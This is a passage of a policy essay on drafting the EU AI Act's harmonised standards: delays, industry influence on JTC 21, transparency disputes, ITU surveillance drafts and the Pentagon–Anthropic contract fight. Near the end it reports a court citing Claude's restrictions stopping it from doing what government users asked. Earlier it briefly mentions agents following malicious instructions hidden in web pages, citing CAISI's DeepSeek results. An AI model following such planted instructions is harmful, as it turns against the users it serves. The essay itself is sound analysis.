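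Outsiders will see the small group's drafts before anyone adopts them, unlike the work of SAGE, the closed group that designed the GSM ciphers. But they may not see why the group chose one wording over another. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

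The objection remains largely untested because the quality management standard went through the full procedure. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment on the draft, in addition to the national members. National members then approved it in a formal vote. The six drafts given to the small group will be a better test of the objection.

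### How the delay moved the law

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they instead apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or twelve months after for AI built into regulated products. The duties would apply on fixed final dates even if the tools were still unavailable.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes how interest groups reacted. SME United, which represents small businesses, supported the link to standards. Connect Europe, a telecom industry group, and the GSM Association wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates because companies could plan around them. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay itself.

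The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adopted the fixed dates. It postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Its preamble cites "the delayed availability of standards" as a reason for the postponement, along with late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

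So the committee delayed a law's protections by missing its deadline, although no legislator had given it that power. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone in JTC 21 delayed the work for this purpose. Still, a company that wanted the duties to start later had no reason to hurry the drafting. Fixed dates weaken the incentive to delay, because the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready, unless the EU changes the law again.

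The sixteen-month postponement also means that more systems may never have to comply. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Many AI products change often enough to lose this exemption, but a provider might leave a hiring tool that works adequately unchanged for years.

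In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU should have used the amendment to fix this. Someone who thinks the Act is about right could still agree that the amendment only gained time, since the extra time helps only if the committee can now finish the standards.

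As a fallback, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### Can the rest be ready by December 2027?

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. Most of the published documents do not give companies a way to comply with the Act. One, for example, sets out competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. The table covers the main standards meant to support the Act, and combines a July list from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with later information where available.

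| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry ended 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry ended 30 July 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry ended 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September 2026 |
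| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Enquiry finished by July 2026; another vote to follow |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Enquiry ended 16 July 2026 |

In October the European Parliamentary Research Service confirmed that everything except EN 18286 was still under development.

EN 18286 took just under nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to legal effect. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If later standards take about as long, those on risk management and cybersecurity would take effect in late April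 2027. Those on bias and data quality would follow in August or September, about three months before the duties apply.

This estimate is based on a single case and could be wrong in either direction. Skipping the formal vote would save at least eight weeks, the length of the vote. But a quality management standard is easier for the Commission to approve than a text on bias, and the cybersecurity draft has slipped before. Its entry in a standards catalogue, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, lists August 2025 as the due date for a stage it reached only in May 2026.

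The standards will therefore probably be ready just before the AI Act's requirements apply, and only because the EU postponed those requirements. Three months is little time for a company to change how it collects data, and the mobile operators had asked for a year. Companies have another option for cybersecurity, because a system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

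The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards for AI inside regulated products. These will combine the AI Act with existing product laws, and they have to build on the general standards once those have legal effect. If the general standards slip much further, there will be little time to finish the product standards before August 2028.

### What the first standard requires

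EN 18286 sets out requirements for establishing and maintaining a quality management system, which covers governance, documentation and control over a product from design to retirement. Its legal effect is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), suggests with the claim that "This standard changes everything." The standard supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act, the rule on quality management, but a company that follows it still has to show by other means that its system is accurate, secure and fair.

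The committee thus finished the standard about the company first. The standards about the product are coming later, including those that could set a measurable level of protection. The cybersecurity draft, for instance, is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately addresses a vulnerability. Such criteria would be more useful than an instruction to consider vulnerabilities, but they also give experts more to disagree about.

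Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are mostly outside this work. EN 18286 applies when someone builds one into a high-risk product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for those duties.

### Routes that moved faster

#### The code of practice for general-purpose models

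For frontier developers, the EU used a code of practice instead. Independent experts chosen by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024 and took comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline but less than ten months after drafting began. The experts did not need national standards bodies to vote for the code, and they had a fixed date to work towards because the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025.

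The code's safety chapter covers the models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Developers who sign must write a safety framework, evaluate their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Some of these requirements are measurable, such as the two-day deadline for a first report on an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify that decision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

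Parts of the code are open to interpretation. Commitment 8 requires developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". Fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still discussing how companies should interpret this commitment, and offered a checklist.

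The code does reach the leading companies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the first enforcement test in October, and by November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). However, the code lacks the legal effect of a harmonised standard. The Commission presents it as a comparable compliance tool, but under the 2026 amendment, codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity.

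#### ETSI's security standard

ETSI has had a group on AI security since October 2019. Its main standard, EN 304 223, began as a code written by the British government, which released a draft for comment in May 2024 and published the final version in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification by April 2025 and announced it as a full European standard in January 2026, 20 months after the British draft.

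EN 304 223 has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers must assess threats such as poisoned training data, protect their models and data, control their suppliers, and test a system's security before release. The standard covers generative AI, so it applies to frontier models. However, it is a baseline that requires security tests without setting a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

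ETSI had a usable text a year before JTC 21's cybersecurity draft reached public enquiry, because it started from a nearly complete document and did not have to satisfy the Commission's lawyers. The lack of that legal check also means that following ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and the IEC published their standard for managing AI within an organisation in December 2023, before the AI Act was final. A company that adopts it must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself regularly. It can then pay an independent body to certify that it does. Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced its certification in January 2025. But the certificate concerns how a company manages AI, so one certified company could sell a much less secure model than another.

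The standard was ready early, but the Commission ruled it out for Article 17. Accepting it would have saved time but meant using a standard written for a different overall objective.

#### NIST and CAISI

In January 2021, the US Congress told NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risk within two years. NIST published it in January 2023, almost exactly on time. The framework groups its advice under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. NIST consulted widely but wrote the text itself and did not need anyone's formal consent.

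NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closer to measurement. It took over from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and tests frontier models, often under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, when used as an agent that carries out tasks on its own, was on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American frontier models it tested. A standard could use a figure like this, but CAISI did not set a level that models must reach. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

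| Text | Usable since | Level or process? | Reaches frontier models? | Presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | October 2026 | Process | Only inside high-risk systems | Yes, for Article 17 |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Mostly process, with some deadlines | Yes, if the developer signs | No |
| EN 304 223 | April 2025, as a specification | Mostly process | Yes, voluntarily | No |
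| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Process | Through the company, voluntarily | No |
| NIST framework | January 2023 | Process | Yes, voluntarily | No |

None of the five sets a general level of safety or security that a model must reach. The texts that were completed faster did not need formal legal approval, and they mostly set out good procedures for companies to follow. Experts can agree on such procedures more easily than on a required level.

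### Forty-one months of new models

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before the Commission made its request in May 2023. Before the first standard took legal effect, OpenAI had also released GPT-4o, its first "reasoning" models, GPT-5 and several later versions. During the twelve-week enquiry on EN 18286 alone, it released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Google and Anthropic released new leading models.

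The Act became final only in July 2024, so a fairer measure of the committee's lag is 27 months, not 41. Even so, no plausible reform would let a European standard keep up with individual releases, because one enquiry lasts about as long as the gap between releases.

Whether that matters depends on the standard. A duty to document training data or keep records of incidents does not go out of date when a new model appears, but a test does. In 2023 most people used leading models by typing questions into a chat window, and by 2026 companies were selling the models as agents that could use software and act on what they read. A security test written for a chatbot could miss an attack hidden in a web page that an agent visits. The standards that could do most to guarantee protection therefore go out of date soonest, and they also take the longest to write.

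### Would earlier standards have been worse?

A defender of the slow process can answer that an earlier standard would have locked in immature methods. NIST conceded in its 2023 framework that there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. If JTC 21 had met its original deadline, it might have written a standard with tests for chatbots, which companies could then have used as a legal defence for selling agents. Companies that had spent money on passing those tests would also have had a reason to resist new ones.

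The danger is real for tests but much smaller for procedures. ISO and NIST both had usable texts on managing risk by the end of 2023, so immature science does not explain why Europe waited until October 2026 for a standard on quality management. It better explains the delay on bias and robustness, where the experts disagreed about substance.

Waiting also leaves companies to release products with whatever tests they choose, and customers usually can't compare the results. A standard that labels its tests as provisional would at least make the results comparable. It could put the lasting duties in the main text and the test methods in a part that the committee can replace more easily, much as the GSM specifications started with one cipher and eventually allowed for several.

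European procedure makes such replacement slow. CEN-CENELEC has promised that JTC 21 will start work on the next version of the fast-tracked standards immediately after publication. If a second edition of the cybersecurity standard took as long to go from request to legal effect as EN 18286 did, a first edition published in January 2027 would remain current until mid-2030. A revision should be quicker because the committee would start from a finished text, but it would still need a public enquiry and another review by the Commission.

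## Do companies control the writing of AI standards?

JTC 21 will decide how a company has to check a hiring system for bias, and many of its experts work for companies that sell or use AI. Companies and consultancies probably supply about half of the experts, and a large firm can present its views through several channels. But nobody has publicly shown that a company weakened a particular clause. The committee's papers are not public, so outsiders would struggle to find such a clause if it existed.

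Who sits on the committee matters more for an AI standard than for a toy standard, where engineers can measure hazards such as how fast a toy burns. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The Act requires the risk left in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not specify how much bias that allows, so the committee will make part of that choice.

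### Counting the experts

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. In January 2025 a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying tried to reconstruct one. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom posts described as taking part, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. They counted 143 people:

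| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not stated | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the list. The largest technology firms were a small part of this group, although the article's subtitle is "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, and civil society had as many. But Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, while most European companies had one.

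The sample is missing at least 57 experts, since the Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 registered. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (if none of the missing experts worked for them) to 68% (if all of them did).

Some kinds of participant were probably more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think so. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act, for example, has a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that a civil servant lacks. The group also couldn't confirm that everyone on its list was a member, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

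According to the European Commission, however, a survey launched in March 2025 by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a closed platform, and the Commission did not report how many people answered.

The two counts may describe much the same committee but classify consultants differently. The campaigners counted 24 consultants as part of industry. If self-employed consultants called themselves independents in the other count, many of the same people would have been counted outside industry. Without the 24 consultants, industry's share of the campaigners' sample falls from 55% to 38%. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, which cannot be determined from either count.

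The evidence on national committees, which decide how each country votes on a draft, is firmer because some of them publish their membership lists. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the seats in France and 2% (two of 89) in Britain.

The campaigners think the EU was wrong to leave decisions about rights to private bodies, and they later filed the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. But they published their method, so readers can judge the count.

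### More than one voice

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously. They explained why counting a firm's seats may understate its influence.

A company can join the national standards body of every EU country where it has a branch, and its employees can then attend JTC 21 as experts from different countries. One expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands and express very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also saw experts defend comments from colleagues in another country's delegation. Because the committee works by consensus, this can mislead it into thinking that one company's position has broad support.

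Interviewees said that a company may pay a consultant to join the national body in a country where it has no office. Participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly. The claim about paid consultants is the hardest to check because the sources are anonymous and the article does not identify a client.

Companies can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A firm that already has an internal policy on testing for bias, for example, can submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the firm has to change. Everyone else then has to argue for changes to the firm's text, though the policy may well be good and somebody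 has to write a first version.

Few people have time to work on AI standards. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work there and at most five wrote the standards. Someone from a non-profit organisation needed nine months just to get access to the documents. The EU pays for some groups to take part, but the European Trade Union Confederation's grant averages €366,000 a year and covers all its work on standards, including AI.

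Microsoft is the clearest example of a firm with both the people and the time for standards work. Its employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, and the committee held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they still have some discretion, according to one participant, who said "the real influence is in how you say things".

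None of the interviewees the article names spoke for a technology company, and several represented groups that wanted stricter rules. But their accounts resemble what consumer and environmental representatives told Volpato and Eliantonio about ETSI, where one large member could outvote them. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 and had less reason to criticise it, also told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations usually had more resources than non-profit groups. He added that many participants preferred standards about best practice to "enforceable requirements".

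### The Commission's defence

The European Commission accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry had a majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Companies know how AI systems work and make up most of the organisations that will have to follow the standards. The Commission added that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than in the work on other product safety laws.

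Some of these outsiders hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The campaigners also interviewed people from civil society, who thought they were improving the drafts.

The need for expertise is a good reason to include engineers from AI companies in standards work, but it doesn't justify letting one firm speak through several delegations or letting consultants keep their clients secret.

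The Commission's stronger argument is that it can refuse a bad standard. Seven of its officials were registered as observers when it replied to the Ombudsman, and they could spot problems early. The Commission used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards for earlier laws, but EY has people on JTC 21, so the Commission is reviewing the AI standards itself. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

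This review works best where the law is precise. Officials can reject a standard that omits a duty in the Act, but they have weaker grounds for rejecting one that sets a generous limit for "acceptable" risk, because the Act gives no number to compare it with. The European Commission also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

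### The fight over the word "risk"

The best-documented attempt to bring a weaker text into the European standards was a push to make ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at ISO and the IEC, and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An expert who sat on both committees said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it.

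The disagreement was partly about what "risk" means. The AI Act uses the word for risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 uses it for risks to the organisation. The same expert said that under the ISO definition a company could have weighed people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. For example, a firm might have decided that correcting a bias in its hiring tool would cost more than the bias was likely to cost the firm.

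The proposal failed. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and departing from the rest. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

The companies backed a weaker text but did not get it, so this attempt did not compromise the European standard. It isn't clear that anyone wrote the definition to weaken protection. ISO expects its standards to use a common definition of risk, and the expert said nobody on ISO's AI committee had challenged that definition until JTC 21 looked at it as part of a law. American companies also had an ordinary reason to want one standard for all their markets.

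The dispute delayed work on quality management by over a year. Some interviewees suspected large technology firms of causing delays on purpose to keep the work at ISO, but the article gives no evidence beyond their suspicion.

Weaker text could also have come in through the other ISO standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development on the committee's project list closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. The list named an editor for seven of those texts, and six of the editors represented companies. An expert said that lobbying by technology firms often limited ISO's AI standards to recommendations, which companies may ignore. But only requirements can give a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 cannot simply copy recommendations. The expert did not name a clause that had been weakened this way.

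According to the public record, industry has a majority or near-majority, could plausibly use it in several ways, and made one attempt that the committee rejected. The record contains no proven case of a company weakening a clause in a European standard. To find one, a researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on each, and the names of the commenters' employers.

### What outsiders can read

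Researchers can get much of this for mobile phone standards, but not for AI standards:

| | 3GPP | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Public, with their organisations | Closed; the internal list gives only the national body |
| Proposals and early drafts | Public | Closed |
| Draft for public enquiry | Already public | Open for comment |
| Meeting reports | Public | Closed |
| Finished standard | Free to download | Usually for sale, but the public has a right of access once it is cited |

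Outsiders could learn that 3GPP's members refused to add forward secrecy to 5G's main identity check, although the papers did not include the reasons. If someone made a similar proposal in JTC 21, outsiders would probably not know about it.

Companies also dominate 3GPP, which refused forward secrecy but adopted the encryption of subscribers' identities that European police opposed, so a corporate majority doesn't determine whether a standard will be strong. 3GPP's openness didn't prevent the refusal, but it let people outside the committee criticise the decision and ask who had made it.

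JTC 21 has published more about its work than European committees usually do. It has a website, and ETUC coordinates a public newsletter about it. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben published a progress chart of several dozen projects, which he called "highly unusual". This information covers the subjects and the timetable but doesn't show who proposed which wording.

The Commission gives personal data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping minutes and member lists from the public. It suggests that anyone interested can apply to join through a national standards body. Joining may help a person influence a draft, but members have to accept confidentiality rules that limit what they can tell the public. A participant from a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory the rules were so broad that "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee".

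Closed meetings may help experts compromise, because their employers' rivals and the press can't read every remark. This is a weaker reason for hiding which company submitted a written proposal. 3GPP discloses that information, and competing phone makers have worked under that rule for years.

### Two court rulings

The argument for opening JTC 21's papers rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the first, *James Elliott Construction* (October 2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. It also held that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts before references to the standards appear in the Official Journal.

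The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, came in March 2024, after two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people should have free access to the law. The Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards that have taken legal effect. Since October 2026, that should include EN 18286, the quality management standard.

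The Court did not decide whether the public may also see how a standard was drafted. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if a standard is law, the principles of openness and transparency should apply to its drafting too. The European Commission answers that a draft has no legal effect before it is cited, and that minutes and experts' contributions never become law. It says it must refuse to release these documents because doing so would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

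The Commission's reading fits what the Court decided. But it means that the public enquiry is the only time people can both read the rule and influence it, and they may never learn who wrote it. For an ordinary EU law, citizens can at least find out which institution proposed the text and how their representatives voted.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. On 16 July, before the Commission had answered, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In August the Commission replied that the responsible department did not hold such documents. The group did not ask the Commission to review that answer.

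In January, the Commission told the campaigners that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's position seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law. She asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of the members' names and employers.

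The Commission changed its emphasis in its February 2026 reply. It acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the technical content was up to the standards bodies.

The Commission also rejected the campaigners' main proposal, which was to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

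That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but the campaigners had also asked for smaller changes that would not exclude anyone. They wanted the public to be able to read the minutes and to know who the experts' employers and the consultants' clients were. The Commission's only reply about publishing names and documents was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

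Anjinho was not yet satisfied, and in April 2026 she asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes or lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of their standards was "meaningful" and substantive, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made suggestions.

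The Ombudsman's decision clears only the Commission. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and she did not rule on whether companies dominate JTC 21 or have weakened its drafts. Her suggestions to the Commission are not binding.

### A proposal to publish the names

By then the Commission had proposed a new regulation, in October 2026, to replace the one from 2012. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and write free access to standards developed under EU law into legislation. It is also meant to cut the average time needed to develop a standard from six years to four.

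The most important part for JTC 21's critics is the requirement to name participants. Standards bodies would have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from a Greek open-technology organisation. This would largely settle the dispute over who is on a committee. The list would be less informative about consultants unless they also had to name their clients, and it would not show who asked for which change.

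The proposal has support from groups that want easier access to the system. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which expects open-source communities to benefit. On 3 December, Small Business Standards and two other business associations welcomed its aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), but called for stronger representation of small companies.

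Money may remain an obstacle even if the rules change. At a hearing in March 2026, an ETUC adviser said that membership fees kept non-commercial groups out of standards bodies, according to the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups. An organisation with the right to take part still needs money for the fees and staff to attend.

Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation. JTC 21 is due to finish its main standards before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so much of the drafting will probably be over before anyone has to publish the names.

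## What might governments want from AI standards?

Governments have fewer seats than companies on the AI committees, but they caused the worst weaknesses in telecom standards because they wanted to listen to calls and keep strong encryption away from other countries. They have similar aims in AI, and some new ones, such as knowing where the most powerful chips are. So far they have pursued these aims mainly through laws, contracts and export rules, which leaves less evidence of what they want from standards committees.

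### Surveillance: the face recognition draft at the ITU

The best-known attempt to write surveillance into an AI standard was at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. It began when the state-owned operator China Telecom submitted a *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017) that September. In November the ITU registered a draft on face recognition in surveillance systems.

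In December 2019, the Financial Times reported, based on leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. Few outsiders had noticed the proposals before then.

According to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, the face recognition draft required systems to store people's facial features in a database, including their race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. Suggested uses included police checks on people in public places and searching the local population for fugitives on a list. Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy rather than a technical specification. ITIF warned that such a database could support ethnic profiling, which China already practised against the Uyghurs.

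The companies had a commercial motive too. Wouters writes in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* that many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy, and that African states in particular often lack the resources to write their own. A company whose product already matches the standard has an advantage in those markets. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) noted that an ITU standard for street lights resembled one of ZTE's products. China Telecom is state-owned, so its wish for sales is hard to separate from the government's wish for influence.

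The face recognition draft failed, although Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* had predicted quick approval. In March 2020 the ITU moved the draft to its traditional approval process, which it uses for texts with policy or regulatory implications and which gives member governments a formal say. It stopped the work in April 2021, according to its page for *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The page gives no reason. The bad publicity may have contributed, but no public document confirms this.

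In the same month, the ITU (2021) sent a related standard on video surveillance out for final comments. Huawei, Dahua and China Telecom later supported *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022), and the ITU has since worked on *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2025).

| Subject of the ITU draft | Result |
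|---|---|
| Face recognition in surveillance systems | Stopped in April 2021 |
| Processing surveillance video close to the cameras | Sent for final comments in April 2021 |
| High-definition surveillance cameras for 5G | Approved in December 2022 |
| Vehicle recognition in video surveillance | Sent for final comments in October 2025 |

Other governments have tried to limit what these standards cover. In January 2022 Germany, Romania and the United Kingdom submitted a *Proposal to delete references to emotion, age and gender recognition* (2022) from another draft AI standard. Only ITU members can open the document, so the public can see its title and sponsors but not their argument.

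ITIF blames the ITU's structure. Governments make the formal decisions there and drafts are closed, whereas bodies such as 3GPP and the IETF are open and led by industry, which ITIF thinks protects them from bad proposals. It also cites a 2012 ITU standard for inspecting internet traffic that included an option to inspect encrypted traffic. Closed drafts do make objections harder, but ETSI includes companies as well as public authorities, and it still produced A5/2 and TEA1. 3GPP writes interception standards because national laws require them.

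The face recognition draft posed a different danger from those ciphers, because a surveillance system can be secure against hackers and still harm the people it watches. The draft is evidence that a state-owned company tried to spread surveillance through an AI standard, but not that anyone tried to weaken AI security.

### Military and intelligence use

The EU's AI Act exempts systems meant or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. The Act still covers a hospital's use of a system that is also sold to an army, and police use of a military system for ordinary law enforcement. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI also lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

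These exclusions remove one reason to weaken AI standards, because an intelligence agency can buy a system without the Act's safeguards whatever JTC 21 writes. But intelligence agencies weakened phone encryption to get access to other people's calls, and an exemption for their own equipment would not have given them that. An agency that wants to read what people type into a chatbot, or to tamper with a system abroad, would still benefit from weak civilian security.

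#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, the main public dispute has been about whether an AI company may limit what the military does with its product. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".

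Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. The following month he threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation.

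The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August the district court held that the designation was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. A month later an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems, partly because built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably agree to one.

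A serious argument for the department's position is that elected leaders, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for how the military acts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, but not that this obliged the company to sell Claude for uses it considered unsafe.

The two sides were negotiating a contract rather than a standard, and the restrictions concerned what the customer could do with the system, not how well it resisted attackers. But Hegseth's clause applies to every supplier, so it could influence standards indirectly, much as the NSA's purchasing rules created demand for ML-KEM used alone, without a second algorithm. A company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to oppose any standard that would require it to restrict military customers. There is no public evidence that any company has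 done so.

### Control of hardware

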